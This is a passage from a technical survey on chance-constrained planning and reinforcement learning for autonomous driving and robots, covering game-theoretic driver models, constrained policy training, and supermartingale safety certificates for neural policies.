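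Engle and colleagues leave open how to make the robots follow it, since it may favour some over others. They suggest an outside arbitrator could set the objective, for example to settle who has right of way. Traffic law already does some of this for human drivers, but doesn't specify how many metres each driver should give up.

### How people choose

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) cites work by Kita, who modelled highway merging as a game and found that the game explained drivers' behaviour better than a fixed threshold for an acceptable gap. The survey also stresses that people reason only a few steps ahead. *Level-k* models represent this limit. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule, such as holding their speed, a level-1 driver responds optimally to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver to level-1 drivers, and so on.

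In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) tested such models on drone footage of 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians at a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. They set up a new game each second for every turning vehicle. Drivers in the game first choose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then a trajectory. The payoffs combine progress, distance from other vehicles and respect for pedestrians' right of way.

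One study compared 25 driver models from three families: drivers who ignore what others want, mixtures of level-0 and level-1 drivers, and drivers who play a Nash equilibrium with errors. In the equilibrium models, an action's probability falls exponentially with the payoff the driver gives up by choosing it. These models fitted best when drivers also considered the most extreme trajectories others might take. They usually predicted held-out data best too. However, when drivers considered only one trajectory for each other vehicle, the equilibrium model predicted worse than the other 24.

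The size of the errors depended heavily on the situation. For one of the two best-fitting models, the average precision was 28 for drivers preparing to turn left and 386 for drivers in the middle of a right turn. An action with a payoff 0.01 lower than the equilibrium action's, on a scale from −0.75 to 1, is 76% as likely as the equilibrium action at a precision of 28, but only 2% as likely at 386. Sarkar and Czarnecki conclude that no single model suits every situation.

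This is only limited support for the planners. It concerns coarse choices such as "wait" or "turn", whereas CCILQGames and Ren and colleagues' planner compute an equilibrium in every small adjustment of speed and steering. Those planners also have no term for a driver who picks the wrong manoeuvre. When a game had several equilibria, Sarkar and Czarnecki measured a driver's error from the nearest one, so two drivers following different equilibria could both have counted as nearly error-free. A good fit therefore doesn't rule out the mismatch in the merge.

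Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, tested models of driver behavior on 1,678 games between turning and oncoming vehicles, from Waterloo and from intersections in Germany. They gave each model a free parameter for the level of safety a driver wants, from −1 to 1, and counted a match if any value reproduced what the driver did. The table lists some of the models and the percentage of games each one matched.

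| Model | Canada, left turns | Canada, right turns | Germany, left turns | Germany, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait if waiting is safe enough, otherwise go | 82 | 91 | 92 | 82 |
| Level-1 | 55 | 65 | 51 | 53 |
| Near equilibrium: any action that is safe enough | 69 | 90 | 70 | 53 |
| Near equilibrium: same manoeuvre | 30 | 45 | 22 | 27 |

If the figures are read as matches rather than predictions, the simple waiting rule, which involves no reasoning about the other driver's aims, did best or tied for best with every group. The distinction matters because a permissive model matches more easily. The "safe enough" equilibrium model needed average safety levels between −0.84 and −0.94, which would mean drivers accept almost any risk. Sarkar and colleagues therefore consider the level-1 model more plausible, despite its lower scores.

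The waiting rule failed to match 8% to 18% of games. Some of those drivers may have had plenty of room to go, so this isn't a rate of dangerous behaviour. But if each error led to a violation, a planner that relied on the rule would have exceeded a 5% risk limit. Drivers may also change their approach during a manoeuvre. At the Canadian intersection, the models had trouble with impatient drivers who crept forward while waiting to turn left.

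### Planning for an unknown driver

One response is to infer the other drivers' costs from their behaviour. Le Cleac'h and colleagues did this with a variant of the Kalman filter, according to *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026). Liu, Niu and colleagues train a neural network on demonstrations to estimate the weights in each driver's cost from past trajectories and a map. They also relax the assumption that drivers are perfectly rational by pulling each driver's policy towards a reference policy that chooses higher-cost actions less often, with a stronger pull in risky situations.

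Liu and colleagues still assume that the resulting policies form a Nash equilibrium, and the players in their game minimise costs without a limit on collision probability. Inferring costs doesn't determine which car goes first either. In the two-car merge, both planners could have all the costs exactly right and still choose different equilibria.

Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, instead test during the drive whether other people are playing the game. A learned predictor proposes several trajectories for each nearby vehicle, with a probability for each. The planner then goes through the vehicles in turn and adjusts the weight of each trajectory according to how well it would serve that vehicle, given the others' current weights:

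new weight = old weight × exp(c × reward)

The reward depends on progress and comfort, with penalties for collisions and closeness. The number c is the planner's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the game explains the driver's observed motion better than the original prediction does. If c is 0, the weights don't change and the planner uses the original prediction, which makes it more cautious. If c is 1 and one trajectory's reward is 2 points lower than another's, each round cuts its weight relative to the other to about 14% of its previous value.

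The method improved on earlier planners by 11% in a benchmark of highly interactive lane changes. It relaxes the assumption that every driver plays an equilibrium strategy, but it penalises collisions without bounding their probability. The confidence value also reflects past motion, so it can be high just before a driver who seemed to be yielding changes their mind.

In a *Bayesian game*, the planner doesn't need to know each driver's intention. Huang and colleagues give every driver a set of possible types, such as "aggressive" and "conservative", and compute the best trajectory for each type. They treat each type as a separate player, which under minor assumptions lets them find an equilibrium by solving a single optimisation problem. The method requires known probabilities for the types instead of known costs, and all the drivers have to agree on those probabilities. They justify this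 by assuming that everyone can see the same past motion and draws similar conclusions from it.

A car playing the Bayesian equilibrium minimises its expected loss, and this can violate a chance constraint. Suppose going first would save the car 4 seconds, the other driver has a 10% chance of being a type that won't yield, and the designer treats a conflict as equivalent to 30 seconds of delay. The expected loss from a conflict is 3 seconds, less than the 4 seconds saved, so the car goes first and accepts a 10% risk of conflict. A 5% chance constraint that counted the driver's type as part of the uncertainty would forbid this.

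Sarkar and colleagues drop the assumption that the planner knows how others reason. Their planner starts with a list of driver models and safety levels, discards those that the other driver's actions contradict, and chooses the action with the best worst-case result under those that remain. In simulations of three situations that often precede crashes, this planner and the level-1 model succeeded more often on average than the equilibrium models. The method assigns no probabilities to the driver models, so it gives no bound on the probability of a collision, and it doesn't protect against a driver who fits none of them.

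In a *contingency game*, a car plans a separate continuation for each intention another driver might have. Huang and colleagues note that existing solvers are far too slow for many vehicles, and they show that their single-optimisation approach also applies to these games. In the two-car merge, A could hold its speed for one second, see whether B speeds up or drops back, and then take the other role.

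Such a plan can keep the probability bound if the designer imposes the chance constraint on each continuation separately. If the risk is at most 5% when B yields and at most 5% when B doesn't, the overall risk is at most 5%, however likely B is to yield. This requires B's actual behaviour to be among the listed possibilities, and the 5% has to include the chance that A misreads it. Waiting also means that A has to accelerate harder afterwards. A car that has to gain 2.32 m in three seconds needs a steady acceleration of 0.52 m/s², but 1.16 m/s² if it spends the first second watching.

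## Training a policy under the limit

Ren and colleagues' proof covers only rules of the form action = −K × state − α. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026), which studies the same kind of game, also defines the equilibrium in terms of K and α. The proof doesn't apply to a neural network, because the network computes actions from the state using many thousands of weights instead of K and α, and training sets those weights without solving the game's equations.

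The planner's safety margin doesn't carry over to the network either, because the planner computes the gap's standard deviation from linear equations. If the network corrects disturbances more slowly than the planner assumed, the standard deviation is larger and the same mean gap carries more risk. A nonlinear policy also may not produce a Gaussian gap.

The chance constraint applies to any policy, so a designer can impose it during training. In reinforcement learning, the simulator takes the place of M. It draws the disturbances and moves the other cars, so any risk the policy achieves in training is its risk in that simulator.

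### Expected cost in place of probability

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *constrained* decision process adds a cost for each step and requires the expected total cost to stay below a limit.

Expected totals suit the standard training method, the *policy gradient*. It runs the policy many times and adjusts the network's weights to make an action more likely if a high total reward followed it. On average, these adjustments point in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, and the algorithm needs no equations for how the cars move. The same calculation gives the direction in which expected cost falls fastest. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) explains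 that expected cost is also linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. If the process is finite and its transition probabilities are known, finding the best policy within a limit on expected cost is therefore a linear program. The policies that satisfy a chance constraint generally form a nonconvex set, which is much harder to search.

But a limit on expected cost doesn't in general bound the probability of a violation. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) raise this objection in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, as do Ono and colleagues. A designer can still get a bound from such a limit through Markov's inequality: if a non-negative cost averages at most ε × d, it exceeds d with probability at most ε. To keep the total intrusion into the 3 m zone below 1 m on 95% of trips, it is enough to hold the average to 5 cm.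 But this condition can be too strict. It rejects a policy that intrudes by 10 cm on every trip, even though that policy never comes near 1 m.

### Charging for unsafe steps

A better choice of cost gives a joint chance constraint more directly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the following charges for a run of T + 1 steps:

- 1 − ε/(T + 1) for each step in an unsafe state
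- −ε/(T + 1) for each step in a safe state

For the 20-step merge with a joint ε of 0.05, the charge is 0.9975 for a step with the cars too close and −0.0025 for any other step. Over a whole run the −ε/(T + 1) parts add up to −ε, so the total charge is the number of unsafe steps minus ε. Training must keep the expected total at or below zero, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most ε. Every run with a violation has at least one unsafe step, so by the union bound, as before, the probability of a violation can't exceed that expected number.

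The reduction limits only the sum of the per-step risks, so training can allocate the allowed risk to the steps where it helps most. This is an advantage over Ren and colleagues' planner, which divides the risk equally among steps.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps remains conservative because it counts every unsafe step in a run, while the joint constraint counts the run once. If a car that comes too close stays too close for four steps on average, a limit of 0.05 expected unsafe steps per merge allows a violation in only 1.25% of merges. Chen and colleagues show that, for a policy class that can represent any policy, this excess caution reduces reward by at most λεT/(T + 1), where λ is the rate at which the optimal reward would rise if the limit were loosened slightly.

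Counting only the first unsafe step would remove the excess, since the total would then be 0 or 1. But the policy would need the "safe so far" bit as an input, and the training signal would be sparser. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that recent work on constrained reinforcement learning either relies on the union bound or assumes that no violation occurs after some known time. It calls solving the infinite-horizon joint problem without conservative approximations an open challenge.

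### Training on the probability itself

Chen and colleagues also derived a policy gradient for the joint probability. In its simplest form, the algorithm makes every action in a run more likely if the whole run was safe, and otherwise learns nothing about safety from that run. If an untrained policy is safe in 1 run out of 100, the algorithm learns about safety from only that run.

Their improved version gives each step credit for the estimated probability of staying safe from there to the end, as long as the run has been safe up to that step. The policy can therefore still learn from the first 14 steps of a run that fails at step 15. Both versions add the safety gradient to the reward gradient, with a weight on safety that rises after unsafe runs and falls after safe ones, much as in Ren and colleagues' dual ascent.

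The method was tested on a simulated lunar lander that had to stay below a set speed throughout the landing with 95% probability, and on two navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, one with a simple point robot and one with a car. The table compares the improved version with training under an expected-cost limit and training without any limit.

| Task | Result | No limit | Expected-cost limit | Probability limit |
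|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Safety | 84.3% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Point robot | Safety | 80.6% | 89.4% | 94.3% |
| Point robot | Reward | 14.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Car | Safety | 79.9% | 89.4% | 99.1% |
| Car | Reward | 17.7 | 7.9 | 14.6 |

The probability limit gave safer policies than the expected-cost limit in all three tasks, and a higher reward in both navigation tasks. However, the reduction guarantees the required safety only if the trained policy satisfies the reduced constraint. Any policy that satisfied it for ε = 0.05 would have been at least 95% safe. The lander policy was 89.0% safe, so training either missed the limit or used a looser one.

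These averages can hide failed training runs. For the car under the expected-cost limit, the standard deviation is 30 percentage points, about what nine runs at 99% and one at 0% would produce. Someone who deploys a single network needs to know whether its training run failed.

Chen and colleagues' safety theorem also guarantees an average: in the long run, the policies produced during training are safe with an average probability of at least 1 − ε. Training that alternated between a 90% safe policy and a 100% safe one would meet this guarantee at ε = 0.05, but might stop on the 90% safe policy. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm nearly maximises the combined objective before each update to the Lagrange multiplier, whereas the experiments took one gradient step.

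A policy that meets the joint limit exactly can still behave badly. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual objective can reward deliberate failure, because it averages the cost over both safe and unsafe runs, and a failed run may have a low cost. In the paper's small example, one action has zero cost and always fails, while another has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the only optimal policy picks the failing action half the time. A simulated delivery robot, required to succeed in 60% of runs, similarly gave up on some deliveries to save energy.

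Schmid and colleagues instead minimise the cost of safe runs only, since a drone's remaining battery doesn't matter once it has crashed. In the small example, always trying is then also optimal, and safety rises to 50%. The cost of the delivery robot's successful runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7, although its failed runs could now have a high cost. To compute such a policy, they add the cost so far to the state and let the policy choose at the end of each run whether to count it as safe. The method still meets the original limit, because the runs it counts as safe must by themselves reach the required probability.

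### RSGF-RL on a humanoid and a drone

The methods above say little about safety during training. Mestres and colleagues extended an algorithm called RSGF-RL, for "robust safe gradient flow", which checks each update before making it. The algorithm estimates three things from simulated runs: g, the change in the weights that would most improve the reward; V, the expected total charge, which is at most zero when the constraint holds; and v, the gradient of V. It then picks the update direction ξ closest to g that satisfies

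αV + v · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

and adds h × ξ to the weights, where h is the step size and α and β are positive constants.

The term v · ξ is the rate at which the update raises the expected charge. If V is −0.02, the policy has some room, and an update may use part of it. In the drone experiment, α = 0.1 and h = 0.15, so one update can use at most about 1.5% of the remaining room. If V is positive, the update must reduce it. The squared term limits the step length, because a gradient describes the charge accurately only near the current weights. If no direction satisfies the inequality, the algorithm ignores the reward and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the charge.

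With exact values of V and v and small enough steps, a policy that starts safe stays safe at every update. Estimates weaken this. If each update has a confidence error of δ, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ, V stays below the following sum throughout K updates:

remaining initial violation + bias in V + sampling error + (gradient error)² / (2α(β − Lh))

L measures how fast the gradient of V can change. More simulated runs shrink the sampling error but don't remove the bias caused by the shortcuts that practical algorithms use to learn faster.

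#### What the robots did

Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to walk, squat and crawl, with ε = 0.1. The safe set required, for example, a base height of at least 0.4 m while squatting and at least 0.67 m, with limited tilt, while walking. They compared RSGF-RL with PPO (*proximal policy optimization*), a standard algorithm that maximises reward in small steps. With the same task reward, RSGF-RL kept the robot within the height limits in squatting and crawling, while PPO did not. In walking, RSGF-RL had far fewer violations than PPO and a similar final reward.

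For squatting they also ran two established methods for expected-cost limits. CPO (*constrained policy optimization*) looks for the best small update that keeps the predicted cost within its limit. RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and earned more reward. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for the cost to PPO and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. It earned about the same reward as RSGF-RL but was less safe. Ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe states did about as well as RSGF-RL, but only with the right weight, which varied greatly from task to task. Engineers faced the same problem when they set the penalties in Schwarting and colleagues' planner by hand.

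The drone, a small Crazyflie, flew to a target that moved every 5 seconds, while some obstacles drifted at random and others headed towards it. Here ε was 0.05. RSGF-RL kept violations low throughout training. PPO traded safety for reward even with safety penalties, and larger penalties made its training unstable. Mestres and colleagues then ran the trained policies on the real humanoid and drone without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

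#### Where the proof and the experiments part

The theorem doesn't explain why the robots did well. Mestres and colleagues report that training directly on the joint probability tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse, so they used a smoothed form of the cumulative charge that also rewards distance from the edge of the safe set.

They also discounted future charges by 1% per step, as is common in reinforcement learning. An unsafe state at the end of a 500-step humanoid run therefore counts for less than 1% of what it would at the start. By their formula, discounting multiplies the bound on risk by about 30 for the humanoid, which raises it from 0.1 to 3, and by about 2,300 for the drone, whose runs last 1,000 steps. A bound above 1 doesn't limit a probability. A smaller ε in the charges would restore the guarantee but make the policy much more cautious. In practice, the code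 averages charges over segments that begin throughout a run, so it doesn't neglect late violations in this way, but the theory can treat that difference only as bias.

The experiments also used fewer runs than the theorem requires. Suppose each run gives a value between −1 and 1, and the designer wants to estimate V to within 0.01 with a total confidence error of 1% over 6,000 updates, roughly the number in the squatting experiment. Each update would then require about 294,000 runs. Estimating the gradient would require even more, because the number of runs grows with the number of weights. The squatting experiment used 4,096 simulated robots per update and followed each for about half a second.

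The small constant α weakens the guarantee further. For the humanoid it was 0.00002, and since the last term of the bound divides by α, a gradient error of only 0.01 adds at least 2.5 to the bound on V. With the same settings, 6,000 updates are guaranteed to remove only about 6% of an initial violation. Mestres and colleagues say that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that they lack tight values for the biases. The evidence for these policies' safety is therefore the measured violation rate.

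### Tracking a safety budget

Lu and Yi get a guarantee that holds for the policy that training returns, in problems small enough to represent in a table. Their constraint gives each run a budget d for its total discounted cost and allows the run to exceed it with probability at most ε. The algorithm adds the remaining budget to the state, just as Schmid and colleagues' exact method adds a "safe so far" bit. It rounds the initial budget down and every cost up, so rounding can only overstate the risk.

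The *Bellman distributional certificate* is a table that gives the probability of overspending for each combination of state, remaining budget and time. The algorithm fills it in backwards in time. Suppose a car moves closer to the car ahead, which uses one unit of budget, and then meets light traffic with probability 0.9 or heavy traffic with probability 0.1. If the table already gives a risk of 1% in light traffic and 20% in heavy traffic, both with the reduced budget, the risk of moving closer is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%.

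The learner has only the frequency of each outcome in its sample, not the true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so it uses the worst probabilities compatible with the data. If the probability of heavy traffic could be as high as 0.15, the entry becomes 3.85%. The method estimates these ranges once for each state and action and reuses them for every policy, including one that the algorithm chooses using the data. Testing the policies one by one would take far more samples, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

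Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed is

states × actions × (1/((1 − γ)³r²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²))

where γ is the discount factor, r is the acceptable loss of reward, and ρ is how far below ε the comparison policy's risk must be. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. With 1,000 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, the safety term alone comes to 5 billion.

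The result assumes that the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state at will, that each action has only a few possible outcomes, and that a solver can find a near-best policy among those the table certifies. Lu and Yi don't claim that such a solver would be fast. The first obstacle for driving is the number of states. Three cars, each with 20 possible positions and 20 possible speeds, already have 64 million joint states.

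In the test, a policy decides when to charge or discharge a battery in a standard 14-node model of a power grid while keeping lines from overloading, with ε = 0.15. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the algorithm found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials. A baseline that enforced the limit through Markov's inequality returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. With perfect knowledge of the grid, the baseline's reward would have been only 0.2% lower, so the main benefit of the chance constraint in this case was that it needed less data.

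Lu and Yi also offer a version that learns by policy gradient and needs no table of transition probabilities. Training guarantees only that the candidate policy is close to a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement. The safety guarantee comes from testing the finished policy on fresh runs, and the algorithm returns "unresolved" if the policy fails. With ρ = 0.01 and a confidence error δ of 1%, the test takes about 106,000 runs, and for ε = 0.05 it accepts a policy if its measured risk is at most 4.5%.

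### Generating the scenarios that matter

Ordinary training runs may contain few of the situations in which a policy is likely to fail. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, look for such situations and train on them. They first train a policy with PPO and label a sample of its runs as safe or unsafe. They use a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each observation into a few numbers and can generate new observations from such numbers. In the space of these numbers, they fit two boundaries around the states that seem safe, one strict and one lenient. States between the boundaries are "tentatively unsafe", and a second phase of training starts from points that tend to lead to them.

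To turn observed failures into a bound, they use a result from scenario optimisation, the theory behind Li and colleagues' sampled constraints. With k failures in N runs, a boundary with p parameters and a confidence error of δ, the bound on the violation probability is

(k + p − 1 + √(2(k + p − 1) ln(1/δ))) / N

For instance, 50 failures in 1,000 runs, with 11 parameters and δ = 0.001, give a bound of 8.9% against an observed 5%.

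Prashant and Easwaran used N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001 for two simulated tasks, a four-legged walker and a cart that balances a pole. The second phase narrowed the range for the violation probability from 11–41% to 9–18% for the walker and from 21–48% to 10–15% for the cart. Further training with plain PPO left the upper end of the range at 45% for the walker and 43% for the cart. The best competing method, which trains against deliberate disturbances, reached 24% and 19%, with similar rewards.

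The targeted scenarios clearly helped, but an upper bound of 15% is still three times the 5% limit used for the merge. The bounds also depend on the assumptions that every starting state is safe and that the sampled runs are representative of those in use.

### Several learners at once

All of these methods train a single policy while the simulator stays fixed. When every car in a driving game learns its policy, the other cars are part of M for each car, and their policies change during training. If car A has learned to go first in the two-car merge because B always yields, an update that makes B yield less often raises A's risk, even though A's policy hasn't changed.

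*Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) describes the same difficulty for agents with a shared cost budget: when one agent learns, the set of policies open to the others changes. Existing methods enforce the shared limit but don't address which agents should give way to meet it. The paper's method learns to divide the burden for the benefit of the group. In the merge, the same question is who supplies the 4.645 m, which Ren and colleagues settled by penalizing every driver at the same rate.

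Proofs that such learning converges to an equilibrium depend on the type of game. According to *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025), researchers have proved convergence to Nash equilibria in *Markov potential games*, where a single function tracks what each agent gains by changing its own policy. In the simplest case, all agents maximise the same reward. A proof for cooperating agents doesn't cover two drivers who each want to go first, because they don't share a reward.

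Most of this work limits expected costs. *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (2026) uses chance constraints, but applies them to the population as a whole. At each step up to a chosen time, the share of agents in an unsafe region must stay below a threshold with at least a set probability. In traffic, such a rule could limit congestion on a bridge, but it wouldn't stop two particular cars from colliding. Because the rule applies to each step separately, it also doesn't directly limit the probability of at least one violation over the whole period.

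A master's thesis by Araia (2023), *Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, is a closer match to the driving games. It trains several simulated vehicles together and limits the probability of being in a risky state. The game planners were tested at intersections and with larger numbers of vehicles, both of which Araia leaves to future work.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a constrained method on cooperative driving in the MetaDrive simulator, where the vehicles learn from the sum of their rewards. The method matched two standard multi-agent algorithms on total reward, the main objective in the paper. Each evaluation used 10 episodes. A policy that crashes in 5% of episodes would complete 10 without a crash about 60% of the time, so 10 episodes are too few to show whether the cars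 meet a 5% limit.

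## Proving or enforcing the limit for a trained policy

A violation rate measured in simulation always has sampling error, which is large after only ten episodes. If the model M is given as equations, a designer can sometimes prove the limit instead, even when the policy is a neural network. The proof uses a *certificate*, a function of the state that bounds the probability of an unsafe event in that model if it meets certain checkable conditions.

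For systems with random disturbances, the certificate is usually a *supermartingale*, a quantity that never rises on average. Let V be a function that gives every state a number. It proves that the risk is at most ε if

- V is never negative,
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state,
- V is at most ε in every starting state, and
- from every safe state, the expected value of V one step later is no higher than its value now.

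To see why, we can imagine a very large number of runs, each frozen as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. The average of V over all the runs starts at ε or below and never rises. V is at least 1 for every frozen run and never negative, so the share of frozen runs can't exceed ε. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) use this rule in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* to build certificates for more complicated requirements.

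Suppose the gap between two cars, in car lengths, grows by one with probability 0.75 at each step and shrinks by one otherwise. The cars collide when it reaches 0. Try V(x) = (1/3)ˣ, where x is the gap. At a gap of 0, V is 1, as required. V falls to a third when the gap grows and triples when it shrinks, so on average one step multiplies it by

0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 3 = 1

The expected value doesn't rise, and V satisfies the conditions. From a gap of 3, the collision risk is therefore at most (1/3)³ = 1/27, or about 3.7%.

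This bounds the joint risk over unlimited time, and the designer doesn't have to divide ε among the steps. Abate and colleagues point out that the true probability of ever becoming unsafe, as a function of the state, always satisfies the conditions. Every policy therefore has a certificate whose bound is exact, but finding it is difficult.

Now suppose the gap actually grows with probability 0.6. Each step then multiplies V by 1.4 on average, so the last condition fails, and the true risk is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The proof is valid only for a system where the probability is 0.75. In traffic, much of that figure would rest on an assumption about the other driver. The risk is very sensitive to this probability. Abate and colleagues use the same kind of random walk with a probability of 0.51, and even with a starting gap of 10, the chance of reaching 0 is 67%.

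The rule suits neural networks because it looks only one step ahead. The network affects the proof only through its action in the current state, so the proof doesn't require the linear feedback rules or the Gaussian gap that Ren and colleagues' proof relies on.

For many systems, though, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, so no certificate can prove that the risk is below 100%. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, give the example of a system with Gaussian disturbances and a bounded safe set, such as a lane. In the gap example, the probability is above zero only because the gap can grow without limit.

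One solution is to fix the horizon and let V rise slightly. If V starts at 1% and rises by at most 0.2 percentage points per step on average, the risk over 20 steps is at most 5%. Most work on neural policies instead proves a *reach-avoid* property, which means that the system reaches a goal, such as the end of a merge, before it reaches an unsafe state. Researchers usually rescale V to be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/ε in unsafe states, and require it to fall by some minimum amount on average at every step before the goal. Since V can't be negative, it can't fall forever, so the run has to end.

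### Training a network to be the certificate

When a neural network controls the vehicle, a formula for the certificate V is hard to guess, so researchers train a second network to serve as V. Training checks the conditions on V only at sampled states. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that a learned certificate and policy have no guarantee until they are verified.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, alternate between training and checking:

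1. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy.
2. A program called the *learner* trains V on random states and adjusts the policy as well.
3. A *verifier* divides the state space into cells and checks the conditions for every state in each cell.
4. If a cell fails only because it is too large, the verifier splits it. If the cell contains a definite violation, the verifier returns its failed cells to the learner as counterexamples, and training resumes.

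The loop ends with a proof or runs out of time, and a timeout doesn't show that the policy is unsafe. Because the learner adjusts the policy, the proof may apply to a different policy from the one that went in.

The verifier checks a whole cell by doing the calculation at its centre and allowing for the most the result could change within the cell. It bounds that change using *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. The steeper V is, the smaller the cells have to be. Suppose the starting states and the unsafe states are one unit apart. For ε = 0.05, V has to climb from 1 to 20 over that distance, and for a risk of one in a million it has to climb to 1,000,000. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of V, which climbs from 0 to only 3.0 in the first case and 13.8 in the second. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. On a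 collision-avoidance benchmark, these two improvements lowered the risk limit their program could prove from 20% (it failed at 10%) to 0.0001%.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, avoid the alternation. For each cell, they compute a bound on the worst violation of each condition, and they train the networks to reduce the sum of these violations to zero, at which point the proof is complete. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) also builds the check into training, but bounds the network's outputs over a set of states differently.

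The table shows the main results for the alternating method of Badings and colleagues ("learn and check") and the method of Kong and colleagues ("train on bounds"). The "learn and check" certificates have three hidden layers of 128 neurons, while the "train on bounds" certificates have two layers of 16 to 64 neurons.

| Method | System | State variables | Policy | Proved risk | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
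| Learn and check | Four benchmarks, including collision avoidance | 2 | Network, three layers of 128 neurons | 0.0001% | 42 to 175 seconds |
| Learn and check | Triple integrator | 3 | Network, three layers of 128 neurons | 0.0001% | 8 minutes |
| Learn and check | Planar robot | 3 | Network, three layers of 128 neurons | 0.01% | 7 minutes |
| Learn and check | Preliminary test | 4 | Network, three layers of 128 neurons | 0.01% | Up to 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 attempts |
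| Train on bounds | Pendulum | 2 | Network, three layers of 64 neurons | 5% | 7 minutes |
| Train on bounds | Tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | Network, one layer of 64 neurons | 5% | 23 hours |
| Train on bounds | Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | Linear rule | 5% | 32 hours |

In the five-variable result, the controller is the fixed rule "action = −state" and only the certificate is a neural network, so the result isn't about a learned policy. It still improves on an earlier method, which ran out of memory with three variables.

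These proofs are still far from covering driving in traffic. Two cars, each with two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, have eight state variables. With 20 divisions per variable, a grid has 400 cells for two variables, 3.2 million for five and 26 billion for eight. Both groups reduce the number of cells by refining them only where necessary, but Kong and colleagues acknowledge that it can still grow exponentially. The verifier also needs equations for everything that happens between one state and the next. In traffic, these would have to include a probability law for how the other driver reacts and, for a network that drives from camera images, a description of what the camera shows in every state.

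Kong and colleagues scale to ten variables by giving up the complete check. They sample 100,000 states and adjust the last layer of V until the conditions hold at all of them, which takes about 10 seconds. The resulting risk ε is 0.006%, with a confidence error δ of one in a billion, but the conditions may still fail in 0.13% of states. The bound on ε holds only if the conditions are true in those states too. Their share depends on how the designer chose to sample, not on how often the vehicle visits them, so they could include the few states in which two cars nearly touch.

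Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, avoid neural networks, arguing that neural certificates have to be large but verification methods can handle only simple architectures. They use polynomials for the controller and for V, which can change over time. An optimiser can then find both together, but the method doesn't directly help someone who already has a trained network.

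Reinforcement learning may already produce something close to a certificate. Many algorithms estimate a *value function*, the expected discounted reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, a constant minus the value function satisfies certificate conditions. The theorem covers only policies that meet the requirement with probability 1, not those that merely satisfy a chance constraint. The paper tests the idea only on a small grid world.

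### When the dynamics change after the proof

Certifying a policy again after every change would be slow. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how to keep part of a certificate when the dynamics change in a known region of the state space, even if the change itself is unknown. The calculation needs only m, the lowest value of V in that region, with V scaled to be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/ε in unsafe states. The new risk limit is the larger of ε and 1/m.

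This works because the proof can treat the whole changed region as unsafe. V must rise from 1 to m before the system can enter that region, which happens with probability at most 1/m. Outside the region, the dynamics are unchanged, so the one-step condition still holds. If m is below 1, no part of the guarantee holds.

In the paper's example, a robot moves between rooms in a warehouse, and a certificate limits its risk of failing to get from one room to the next to 12%. Then someone spills water in a third room. The lowest value of V there is about 3.3, so the limit rises to 30%, however the water affects the robot's grip. Over 63 such tests, the method took about a thousandth of the computing time of certifying again. On average, it also proved a higher probability of success than certifying from scratch did. Refining the old certificate gave even better bounds but took much longer.

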